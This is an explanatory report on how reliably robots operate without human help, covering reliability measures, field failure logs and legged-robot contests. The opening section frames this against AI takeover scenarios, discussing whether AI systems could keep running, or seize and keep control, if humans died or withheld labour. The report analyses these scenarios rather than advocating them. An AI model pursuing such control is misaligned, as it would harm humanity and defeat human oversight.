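# How reliable robots are without human help, and what that means for AI takeover scenarios

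## What working without human help means and how it is measured

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them by moving about or handling things. In a factory, engineers fix the lighting, the floor and the position of every part to suit the machine. A growing number of robots now work in unstructured settings such as streets, shops, farms and front lines, where nobody has arranged the surroundings for them and where objects, people and ground conditions change. There they break down and get stuck, and people come to help. Reliability engineering, the study of how often machines fail and how long they take to return to service, has measures for this, but roboticists were slow to adopt them. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) called mobile robots "notoriously unreliable" and noted that their designers had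 made little use of the available reliability methods.

The same measures are relevant to some researchers' fears of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some of their scenarios assume that machines could keep themselves running without human help. Whether this is possible is partly an engineering question about how long the machines would keep working if people vanished or refused to help.

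### Self-sufficient AI

The most demanding standard for working without human help is the self-sufficient AI population, which Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR named and defined in January 2026. The population includes AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human died suddenly.

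Just to avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace power plants, buildings and computers. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Cotra's milestone requires AI systems to be doing this work as well as being capable of it. If people still maintain a power station that AI could run through robots, the AI population fails the test.

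This milestone matters to takeover arguments because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would soon lose their power supply and hardware. Until then, people can also withhold their labour, although Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone within ten years, but treats it as a late one. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, also discusses weaker versions of the milestone, such as ones based on how many people a given population of AI systems would still need. AI systems can also depend on people in different ways, not just to different degrees.

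### Five kinds of human help

AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". The British standards body BSI (2023) adds that events trigger this assistance. The car meets a situation it cannot resolve, a person responds, and the car drives on under its own control.

In teleoperation, a distant person controls the robot's movements directly. BSI calls the road version remote driving and specifies that the remote driver performs the driving task in real time. Teleoperation costs more in wages than remote advice because a teleoperator is busy with one robot for as long as it moves, while an adviser can serve many robots in turn if they don't all need help at once.

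Physical rescue means somebody goes to the robot and lifts, pushes or tows it. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a small humanoid crashed in the 400 metres. Remote advice could not have moved it, and helpers carried it off the track on a stretcher (Gil, 2026, *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*).

Repair restores a machine that can no longer do its job. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because its elbow motor has worn down.

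The last kind of help is the supply of energy and parts. This includes replacement motors and electricity for charging, as well as the motor factories, power grid and mines they depend on.

A robot can need none of the first kind of help and still depend entirely on the last. For example, the company Starship operates pavement delivery robots of a sort that Lee describes as a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. If such a robot's software improved until it never again asked a person for advice, it would be fully autonomous on the pavement. But it would still need electricity from power stations with human crews and replacement batteries from factories with human workers. If those people stopped work, the robot would make deliveries only until its charge ran out, perhaps that same afternoon.

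Robot operators log calls to remote advisers, and many log rescues and repairs, but they don't log the work of supplying the robots, such as a grid engineer's. A fleet with a strong record of autonomy may therefore be no closer to running without people.

### Failures and the time between them

A failure is an event after which a robot can no longer do its task as intended, whether the cause is its hardware, its software or its surroundings. An intervention is any human action the robot needs to continue. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. A robot that drops a cup and picks it up again has made an error but needed no help, while a robot with no fault may need a human's advice about an unfamiliar roadworks sign.

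The basic measure is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard estimate:

MTBF = total operating hours / number of failures

Ten robots that run for 100 hours each and fail 20 times between them have a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50 hours. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and NIST leaves that choice to the engineer and the customer. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) put the MTBF of ground robots at between 6 and 20 hours, depending on the definition of failure. The definition alone changed the result about threefold, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between companies that use their own definitions.

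An MTBF yields the chance of a run without failure, provided that failures arrive at a constant average rate. For a run of t hours, NIST's *Exponential*, another page of the handbook, gives a formula equivalent to

chance of no failure = exp(−t / MTBF)

A robot with an MTBF of 8 hours, towards the low end of Carlson's range, has a probability of exp(−3), or about 5%, of running for 24 hours without a failure. Most such robots fail before 8 hours, because a few long runs pull the average up. Only 37% last that long, and half fail within about five and a half hours.

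The table gives the chance of a run without any failure at four values of MTBF.

| MTBF | 24 hours | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 79% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 98% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.8% | 93% | 42% |

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 hours will nearly always get through a one-day trial without failing, but it has only about a 50% chance of getting through a month. It would need an MTBF of about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, to have a 90% chance of running for a whole year without failure.

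### Repair time and availability

Few machines have to run for a year without a fault, because somebody repairs them. A glossary from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, defines mean time to repair, or MTTR, as the average time to return to service. The wait for a technician or a part therefore counts along with the work itself. Availability, the share of time a robot is fit to work, combines the two averages:

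availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If the 8-hour robot takes one hour to repair, its availability is 89%. If the repair takes 8 hours, availability falls to 50%, and if a part takes two weeks to arrive, availability falls to about 2%. An operator can therefore get high availability from an unreliable robot by keeping a mechanic next to it, as many field trials do.

If there is never a mechanic to repair a robot, repair time is infinite and long-run availability falls to zero, whatever the MTBF. Better engineering and spares only delay this. According to the glossary, swapping a failed element for a spare usually doesn't affect availability, because the broken element can be repaired elsewhere later. Ten spare robots, used one after another, would extend an average of 8 hours of service to 88. After that, no working robots would be left unless a person or another robot had repaired the broken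 ones.

In two sets of failures that Carlson examined, people could repair two-thirds in the field. If the remaining third need a workshop, a robot with an 8-hour MTBF would have a failure that needs one every 24 hours on average, even with a capable helper beside it all day.

### Counting interventions

Vehicle reliability is often measured by distance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) define the mean distance between interventions as total distance divided by the number of interventions, and the mean time between interventions as total operating time divided by the same number. They object to raw counts of interventions, which California collected at the time from companies testing driverless cars, because five interventions could have happened over 10 miles or 10,000.

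Paz and colleagues tested an electric cart that delivered mail on the campus of the University of California, San Diego, in the summer and autumn of 2019, with a safety driver on board. Over 89.9 kilometres and 6.9 hours of autonomous driving, the cart averaged 380 metres, or 106 seconds, between interventions. Round trips were between 1.6 and 1.9 kilometres long, so the driver took over four or five times on each. Takeovers lasted 12 seconds on average, so a person was driving for about a tenth of the time. A count of interventions alone would not show this. The same driver made every intervention, and a more nervous or more relaxed driver would have produced a different figure for the same cart.

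If a robot can ask for help, its success rate means little unless it is reported with the intervention rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines this rate as the share of time steps, averaged over all runs, in which an intervention is active, for instance because the robot has stopped or asked for help. One method that the survey describes, Ask Before You Act, uses the uncertainty in the robot's control model to decide when to call a person. If the threshold is set low, the robot calls whenever it is slightly uncertain, so it succeeds more often but wears out its helpers.

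### How errors compound, and what recovery changes

Useful work consists of many steps in a row. To change a motor, a robot must find the right screws, loosen and keep hold of each one, pull the connector and so on, and one bad step can spoil the job. If a machine's parts are independent and must all work, NIST's rule is to multiply their reliabilities to get the reliability of the machine. The same rule applies to steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete all 100 steps 90% of the time, it must succeed at each step roughly 99.9% of the time, which means making a tenth as many errors.

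The calculation assumes that the first error ends the task. People drop screws all the time and pick them up again. If a robot notices and corrects a certain share of its errors, only the rest count:

chance of a fatal error per step = error rate × (1 − share of errors corrected)

If a robot makes an error on 1% of steps and corrects nine in ten of its errors, it has a 0.1% chance of failing the task at each step and completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. It would do equally well if it made a tenth as many errors and corrected none. If it still made errors on 1% of steps but corrected only half of them, it would complete 100 steps about 61% of the time.

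Recovery is harder than the formula suggests. The robot first has to notice that something has gone wrong, which is a different skill from doing the step. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a dissertation on robots whose control programs learn from data, treats detecting likely failures as a separate problem. It argues from the history of driverless cars that reliability in rare situations does not simply follow from more data or from one kind of model, and that engineers have to build mechanisms for it around the model. Even when the robot notices a failure, trying again may not help. A second attempt will probably work if a grip failed through bad luck, but if the part is oily, the next ten may fail for the same reason. Some errors, such as snapping a connector, make a retry impossible.

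Short tests tend to miss problems that build up over time, such as small displacements of objects that the robot cannot correct, because an experimenter resets the scene between trials. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a control model for robots, uses a continuous run to expose these problems. The robot repeats its task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and the experimenters reset the scene only when they must. They record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a cycle or an operator has to abort, and then the run resumes.

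*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes, while robots at work must run for days and can face hazards such as flat batteries and lost networks. Reliability over one length of time does not guarantee reliability over another. For the longest periods, the survey recommends measuring uptime and interventions per operating hour.

### What a faultless run proves

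Companies like to show a robot that works for hours without a mistake. Suppose that a robot runs for T hours and never fails. The estimate for MTBF would divide T by zero, so the data give no best guess and no upper limit. They do give a lower limit. If the true MTBF is M, a clean run of T hours has a probability of exp(−T / M), and that probability drops to 5% when M is about T/3 (more exactly T/2.996). Had the MTBF been any lower, at least one failure would have turned up with a probability of 95% or more. Hence the rule:

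95% lower bound on MTBF, after no failures in T hours ≈ T / 3

In an example from NIST, 800 hours of operation without a failure establish a mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least 267 hours. By the same calculation, 50 hours without a failure establish an MTBF of only about 17 hours. The robot may be far more reliable than that, but the 50-hour run provides no evidence of how much more.

In November 2026 the Chinese company Agibot ran its G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reported that two of the six did not perform well enough to be kept in use. Even a robot that worked the full 24 hours without a failure would have established a mean time between failures (MTBF) of only 8 hours.

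The rule holds only if the tester reports every run. A robot with an 8-hour MTBF has about a 5% chance of running for 24 hours without a failure, so a company that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure-free run to show on video.

NIST points out that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do, because the precision of a reliability estimate depends on the number of failures. A few failures still leave a wide margin of error. For a system with 2 failures in 800 hours, the estimated mean time between failures (MTBF) is 400 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 127 to 2,251 hours. More reliable machines take longer to test. Establishing an MTBF of one year takes about 26,000 hours without a failure, or three years of continuous running. A hundred robots could supply those hours in 11 days, but only if an hour on a new robot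 is as good a test as an hour on an old one.

### Where the assumptions break

The failure rate is often not constant. Engineers describe it for most products with a "bathtub" curve. The rate starts high, falls over some weeks or months as manufacturing defects show up, stays flat for most of the product's life, then climbs as materials wear out. The formula exp(−t / MTBF) and the T/3 rule apply only to the flat stretch. NIST's handbook gives an example of wear-out, a car fuel pump. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of pumps fail within five years. The same wear model gives only 3% in the first year and 94% within twenty. About one pump in 700 would fail during a hundred-hour test, and a tester who assumed a constant rate from that result would greatly underestimate failures in later years.

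Repairing a machine doesn't necessarily make it as reliable as new. A National Academies report on the reliability of defence systems notes that replacing one part of a machine with many parts leaves the machine about "as bad as old", so failures may become more and more frequent despite the repairs. For machines without human help, this period of wear matters most, and trials of new robots hardly cover it.

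The failure rate also changes with the surroundings, so Stancliff and colleagues extended the usual mean time to failure to account for operating conditions. The San Diego mail cart went 414 metres between interventions in the summer and 283 in the autumn. Paz and colleagues attributed the drop to returning students filling the paths.

The other assumption is that failures are independent. Suppose that each of 100 driverless cars is out of action 1% of the time, each for its own reasons. On average, one car is out at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are out together is less than one in ten million. An operator could reasonably plan for two or three being out at once. But on 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same moment in the streets of Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).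 Police attributed the outage to a system fault, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault in something that all the machines share stops them together. Extra cars don't protect against such a failure if they also share whatever failed.

Many robots can also need the same human helpers at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation backed up and left some cars waiting in the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University,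 told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. Staffing for an average day assumes that cars need help independently of one another.

An analysis at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, a problem that is hard to fix when the assistance system handles each vehicle separately. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a hearing that the surge had slowed responses on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

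Waymo still had people to collect its cars, and San Francisco's power came back. If people disappeared or generally refused to work, every machine would lose all five kinds of help on the same day. This would be the widest kind of common-cause failure. An MTBF recorded while technicians were on call and the grid was running does not account for such an event.

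## Failure logs from research robots, rescue robots and space probes

Most early figures on robot reliability come from machines that rescue teams and armies used. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots of seven models from three manufacturers over two years. The robots ran for an average of 8 hours between failures and were fit to work less than half the time. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) added a third year and two more robots. The mean time between failures was now 24 hours, but the robots were still available only 54% of the time. If both figures count the same kind of hours, the average repair took about 20 hours, so slow repairs offset much of the gain. The times varied so widely that Carlson and colleagues warned against using the averages to predict future failures.

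In *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (2005), Carlson and Murphy drew on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). One study covered the robots that searched the World Trade Center after the 2001 attacks, and eight were field tests by a US Army office at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours, as in Carlson's 2004 thesis. In a trial called PANTHER, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

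The component that caused the most failures differed between sets of robots. In the 2003 study, the platform caused 42% of failures among field robots and the control system 29%. A year later, the control system was the most common cause, at 32%. Among the ten studies, one attributed half of all failures to effectors, the parts a robot uses to act on its surroundings, while another attributed 54% to the control system. Improving any single component would not have prevented most of the failures across these studies.

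Other common causes were short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video, which stopped the robots because people were driving them remotely. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), robots of the time relied on teleoperation, and unmanned systems needed many more repair technicians than crewed ones. The robots therefore achieved an MTBF of 8 hours with human drivers using their judgement to avoid trouble.

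### Sorting failures by cause and effect

Carlson and Murphy divided failures into physical and human ones. Physical failures occur in the robot's own systems, such as its sensors, power supply, effectors or control system. Human failures come from the robot's designers or operators. Operators commit slips, in which they mean to do the right thing but press the wrong button, and mistakes, in which they carry out a wrong plan. Carlson classified 44 examples from 13 studies and found more slips than mistakes.

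The scheme also records whether people can repair the failure in the field and whether it is terminal, meaning it ends the mission. In one of the studies Carlson used, 94% of failures stopped the robot from working until someone repaired it.

Thierauf and Scheutz argue in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* that field repair requires a person on the spot, which makes it impractical in the deep sea, in space and in most homes. They want robots to diagnose failures themselves, so they classify each failure by its cause, the conditions in which it arises and its effect. A failure can abort the mission, make the robot deviate from its plan, or only degrade the machine, as when a badly tuned controller strains the motors without yet changing how the robot moves.

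### Weeks indoors, with help from passers-by

A decade after Carlson's studies, researchers were leaving wheeled robots to run indoors for weeks. In the European STRANDS project, robots watched over offices for a security company and guided visitors around a care home in Vienna. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) reports 104 days of operation and 116 kilometres of travel over four deployments. The researchers timed each run until the robot had a failure it could not recover from or an expert stepped in unasked.

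In 2014 the project aimed for runs of 15 days, but its 36 runs lasted 28 hours on average and the longest reached seven days. Most ended when the software crashed or locked up. With sturdier software in 2015, seven runs averaged about nine days, and the longest lasted 28 days before the motors stopped responding to commands. Bugs in the project's own software ended two of the seven, faults in other software or hardware ended four, and a decorator ended one by switching the robot off.

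These run times include nights and charging. During their permitted working hours, the robots spent between 18% and 54% of the time on tasks, depending on the deployment. The run times also include a good deal of human help, because a run continued when a robot asked a passer-by for assistance. If something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety switch stopped it from driving, and the robot asked aloud and on its screen for a push. In about 62 days in 2015, 177 of these requests succeeded, or nearly three a day, and 148 failed. In an empty building, the first press of the bumper would have ended the run, although there would also have been fewer presses without people or moving chairs.

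Robots could get out of some trouble without help by waiting and trying again or by backing up the way they had come. Other methods rarely worked. For example, when a robot stuck on carpet drove its motors harder, it got free in 16 of 263 attempts.

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots were designed to rely on passers-by. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) describes how four of these wheeled robots covered 1,006 kilometres in 1,280 hours between 2011 and 2014, mostly in two university buildings. An operator had to correct a robot's estimate of its own position in 196 of 3,199 deployments. A new method for estimating position raised the average distance between corrections from 4.79 to 8.13 kilometres. More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre of a deployment, largely because the operator had entered the starting position inaccurately.

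Those distances don't account for routine help. CoBots have no arms, so they ask people to call the lift, hold its door and press the button for the floor. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-week trial in which one CoBot travelled 8.7 kilometres and completed 140 tasks. It spent nearly a third of its time waiting for people to help with the lift, confirm that a task was finished or move out of the way. Of the 140 tasks, 66 involved another floor, so people helped it with a lift at least once every 130 metres or so on average. Counting that help as intervention would cut the reported distance between interventions by a factor of more than thirty.

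The building's occupants helped willingly, and a CoBot that waited more than five minutes emailed the research group. One occupant, however, blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, and the group then made the robots pass that person's office more slowly so they would make less noise.

### Forests, a fusion reactor and the deep sea

Robots in forests have recently needed help far more often. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu et al., 2025) describes 16 tree-mapping missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK in 2023 and 2024, using ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kilograms. A safety operator followed with a remote control and intervened 67 times in 2.8 hours, about once every two and a half minutes, or every 60 metres. The operator mostly helped when the software could not find a way through, and most interventions lasted less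 than 20 seconds. Three missions needed no help. One robot was stuck in a bog until the team ended the mission.

Mattamala and colleagues consider the legged hardware mature. Their figures may overstate the software's reliability, because they avoided some areas where the undergrowth was too thick. In the Wytham Woods plot they chose instead, where the undergrowth was about 50 centimetres tall, the average time between interventions ranged from 45 to 102 seconds across missions.

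*ALFRED* (Johnson, Quail and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with an arm that stayed in service for a year in a forest near Edinburgh. It completed 528 passes and never missed a monthly survey, even though its battery weakened and the team rebuilt it for other experiments, taking about six hours for each switch. But the year's surveys produced only 32 hours of recordings. Even if nothing had failed in that time, this would show only that the mean time between failures was at least about 11 hours.

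The team used the forest as a substitute for farmland, which it could not access. Comparable failure logs from working farms and mines are hard to find. Crops pose an added difficulty because a robot's stored map of a vineyard becomes less useful as the vines grow.

Buildings are easier for robots when people have mapped them beforehand. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, inspect a test facility for 49 days and then the hall of the JET fusion reactor in Oxfordshire for 35. Spot recharged itself at a dock between rounds. They report that people had to intervene every 78 hours on average at the test facility and every 140 hours at JET, not counting minor interventions.

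The figure for JET is 35 calendar days divided by six interventions, but the robot stood on its dock for most of that time. Spot's inspection rounds there took 19.5 hours in all, or one intervention for every 3.25 hours of rounds. The same calculation for the test facility gives one per hour. Calendar time has some relevance because software can crash while a robot is standing still, but it is a poor measure of how long Spot could have kept walking. All five of the worst failures at JET came from a program that sometimes shut down the whole system when operators reconnected to it, so the robot might have run longer if nobody had connected.

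A larger log comes from Sentry, an underwater robot that a ship's crew launches for dives of typically 12 to 24 hours. Thierauf and Scheutz used language models to sort reports from 445 dives, about 5,400 hours in all, and settled disagreements between the models by hand. In 43% of dives, something didn't go as planned, but only 5.4% ended early, or about one every 225 hours. Hardware failed most often. The robot's software or its operators resolved many of the problems during the dive, and the crew could work on the robot between dives.

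### Has reliability improved?

The logs count such different events that they do not form a single trend.

| Robots | Event | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue and military robots (Carlson and colleagues) | Any failure | 24 hours |
| CoBots, 2011–2014 (Biswas and Veloso) | Operator corrects position | 5.8 hours of operation |
| STRANDS robots, 2015 (Hawes and colleagues) | Run ends | 214 hours, including charging |
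| ANYmal in forests, 2023–2024 (Mattamala and colleagues) | Safety operator intervenes | 2.5 minutes |
| Spot at JET, 2024 (Staniaszek and colleagues) | Intervention, minor ones excluded | 140 hours, or 3.25 hours of inspection rounds |
| Sentry, dives up to 2024 (Thierauf and Scheutz) | Dive aborted | 225 hours |

Comparisons within one project are safer because the definition stays the same. The average STRANDS run became almost eight times longer in a year, and the CoBots' new software nearly doubled the distance between corrections. Wheeled and legged robots on fixed rounds in mapped buildings have probably become much more reliable, and may now need an expert every few days or weeks. There is no such evidence of improvement for robots finding their own way through dense vegetation.

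Failure logs are better evidence of why robots fail than of how often. The same problems recur across projects, including lost position, blocked paths, crashed programs and weak networks. Engineers can act on these patterns without knowing the precise mean time between failures. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed docks, network drops and recovery times from the start of a deployment.

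The failure rates are based on one or a few robots, and they also depend on the people looking after the robots, who had often built the system. Stancliff wrote in *Planning to Fail* (2009) that most mobile robots needed graduate students or engineers to "coddle" them for hours or days before a brief demonstration. The few highly reliable ones, such as NASA's planetary robots, were very expensive.

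### Machines that nobody can touch

NASA's rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a planned mission of 90 Martian days and worked until June 2018. Nobody could push it, charge it or change a part. Engineers make robots last this long partly through redundancy, or spare capacity for whatever might fail.

Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, work through an example in which two robots must travel for six hours a day and both survive six days. They assume a mean time to failure of 50,000 hours for each robot's propulsion and 40,000 for its computer and power supply. Between them the robots travel for 72 hours, so

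chance that both survive = exp(−72/50,000 − 72/40,000) ≈ 99.68%

If the mission required 99.999% reliability, engineers relying on better parts alone would have to raise the mean time to failure of both modules to 13.8 million hours, or nearly 1,600 years. Sending a third robot as a spare would meet the same target with the original parts. This is feasible, but Stancliff and colleagues estimate that transporting another robot to Mars would cost about $100 million.

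Slow operation also helps a robot last. On the same assumptions, a robot's propulsion, computer and power supply would together fail about once in 22,000 hours of use. That is two and a half years of continuous running, or ten years at six hours a day if parts do not age while idle. Opportunity took 14 years to cover about 45 kilometres, while the STRANDS security robot covered almost as much in five weeks.

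The Mars rover Opportunity steered around obstacles on its own, but people on Earth chose its goals, checked its condition and planned its work, usually one or a few Martian days at a time. When its wheels sank into a dune in 2005, engineers rehearsed the escape with a test rover on Earth and took about five weeks to drive it free. Hawes and colleagues describe Opportunity as having been autonomous for more than ten years. It worked without physical help, but it needed people to make decisions and intervene throughout its life.

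Long-range underwater gliders get their endurance in a similar way. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn this motion into forward travel at roughly one kilometre an hour, which takes very little power. In 2009 a Rutgers University glider crossed the Atlantic in 221 days. Pilots on shore sent it new courses when it surfaced, and a ship collected it at the end. Gliders and rovers mostly travel and take measurements, which is much simpler physical work than a repair technician does.

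Advice cannot replace a robot's broken part or restore its power supply. In June 2018 a dust storm blocked sunlight from the solar panels of the Mars rover Opportunity. NASA sent commands for months without getting a response and ended the mission in February 2019.

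## Contests and outdoor trials of legged robots

A walking robot that stops in mid-stride often falls, whereas the wheeled Mars rover Opportunity could stop at any moment without falling over. Engineers accept this drawback because legs can climb stairs and step over rubble that would stop wheels. Much of the public evidence on how reliably robots walk comes from contests, where the robots' developers do not control the test.

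### Why walking is hard to make reliable

A standing robot behaves like a pendulum balanced upside down. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015), in *No Falls, No Resets*, use a simple model of this:

acceleration of the centre of mass = (c − p) × g / z

Here c is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The centre of pressure, p, is the point under the feet where the ground in effect pushes back. The further c drifts from p, the faster it accelerates away. A robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres up and 1 centimetre off balance will be about 14 centimetres off balance a second later if it doesn't react.

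Speed matters as well as position. The capture point is where a robot would have to centre its pressure on the ground to come to rest:

capture point = c + v × √(z / g)

where v is the horizontal speed. While the capture point lies under its feet, the robot can save itself by shifting its weight. Once the point lies outside them, the robot has to take a step in time, and the ground where it needs to put its foot may be loose, sloping or missing.

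Two-legged robots usually have a higher centre of mass and a smaller base than four-legged or wheeled ones, so smaller errors can make them fall, and a fall is more likely to break something.

### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015), 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks. The robots ran on their own batteries and had a poor link to their operators. They had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and do a surprise task, such as moving a plug from one socket to another.

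Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. The winner, the South Korean robot DRC-Hubo, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It could kneel and roll on wheels, according to IEEE Spectrum, so it didn't need to balance on two feet the whole time.

NPR (2015) reported "dozens of falls" over two days at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. CHIMP, a Carnegie Mellon robot with tracks on its limbs, fell and got up by itself after more than five minutes of trying. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* reports that no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had entered a robot and later collected other teams' accounts of what had gone wrong.

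Each of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Operators were hurrying, although Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. Small differences from practice conditions also caused problems. One robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell, and the eventual winner had trouble with a slightly longer drill bit. Three teams had software bugs that extensive testing on replica courses had not exposed.

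Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. The one Atkeson's team used had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days", and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. Falls made reliability worse. MIT's Atlas did less well on the second day because of damage from the first, and only the manufacturer could repair the robot. Atkeson's team skipped most tasks in the rehearsal, where safety ropes were not allowed, because it expected a fall to wreck the robot.

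In the finals, the same team attempted every task without a fall or a physical rescue and scored 14 points out of 16. Its robot took one 40-centimetre step every four seconds, about a quarter of the speed it could reliably reach. The software estimated the forces pushing on the robot and froze it if the capture point, adjusted for those forces, came too near the edge of its feet. When a forearm failed during the drilling task and the drill began to push the robot backwards, the software froze the robot and an operator rebalanced it.

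The robot was still unreliable, but when it failed it no longer needed anyone to touch it, only a person at the controls. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were responsible for the robots' good performance as well as for many failures. Removing the operators would have prevented both their errors and recoveries like this one.

Walking remained difficult for humanoids after the contest. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response*, a 2019 study of a robot meant to help with bomb disposal, reports that 19 of 33 timed runs succeeded and ten ended in falls. Of the 14 failures, six came from wrong force-sensor readings and four from stubbing a toe on cinder blocks. The researchers then addressed the causes but did not report how often the robot fell afterwards.

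### How training in simulation changed walking

The Atlas teams controlled their robots with equations that described the robot's body and its contact with the ground, so errors in the equations made the control worse. Atkeson and colleagues list more than a dozen ways their equations were wrong, including friction that changed with dust and leaking oil, motors that behaved differently when hot, and delays in the computers.

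Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, reduces the need to get each of these details right. Training usually goes as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulated version of the robot and run many copies of it at once.
2. A neural network receives the simulated robot's joint angles and body tilt many times a second and outputs a movement for each joint. At first the movements are close to random, and the robot falls.
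3. The program scores what happens. It might add points for moving at the requested speed and subtract them for falling or wasting energy.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that led to high scores become more likely. The cycle repeats for what would be months or years of walking, and the falls break nothing.
5. Engineers vary the friction, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the shape of the ground, so that the network has to cope with a range of conditions. They then copy it to the real robot.

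The last step addresses the problem that Atkeson's team had with its equations. If the network has learned to walk on floors both more and less slippery than a given floor, nobody has to know exactly how slippery that floor is.

Engineers choose how a robot's movements are scored in training, but not the gait that results. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) describes a humanoid, Tiangong Omni, that runs with its hands held up near its face. Its developers had designed a human-style arm swing, but training in simulation produced a posture that put less load on the shoulders. Fast arm swings could have overheated those joints before the end of a 400-metre race.

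An early field test took place in February 2020, during a round of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports that a network trained in this way controlled the walking of two four-legged ANYmal robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. People could steer the robots remotely but could not touch them. Even if both robots walked for all four hours, this would show only that the mean time between failures for the walking itself was at least about 2.7 hours.

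The rest of the system was less dependable. The team, CERBERUS, finished fifth of ten in that round. *CERBERUS* (2022), its account of the early rounds, describes a mission in which a software bug repeatedly triggered a robot's return-home command. The supervisor eventually gave up on autonomous exploration and steered the robot from one point to the next.

### The 2021 Subterranean Challenge

CERBERUS won the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, in a cavern in Kentucky. Eight teams took turns sending robots through the same course of tunnels, urban rooms and caves. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and mannequins. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots, over a link that often failed. Legs had become a standard choice by then, and *ArtPlanner* (2023) notes that every team with DARPA funding brought at least one legged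 robot.

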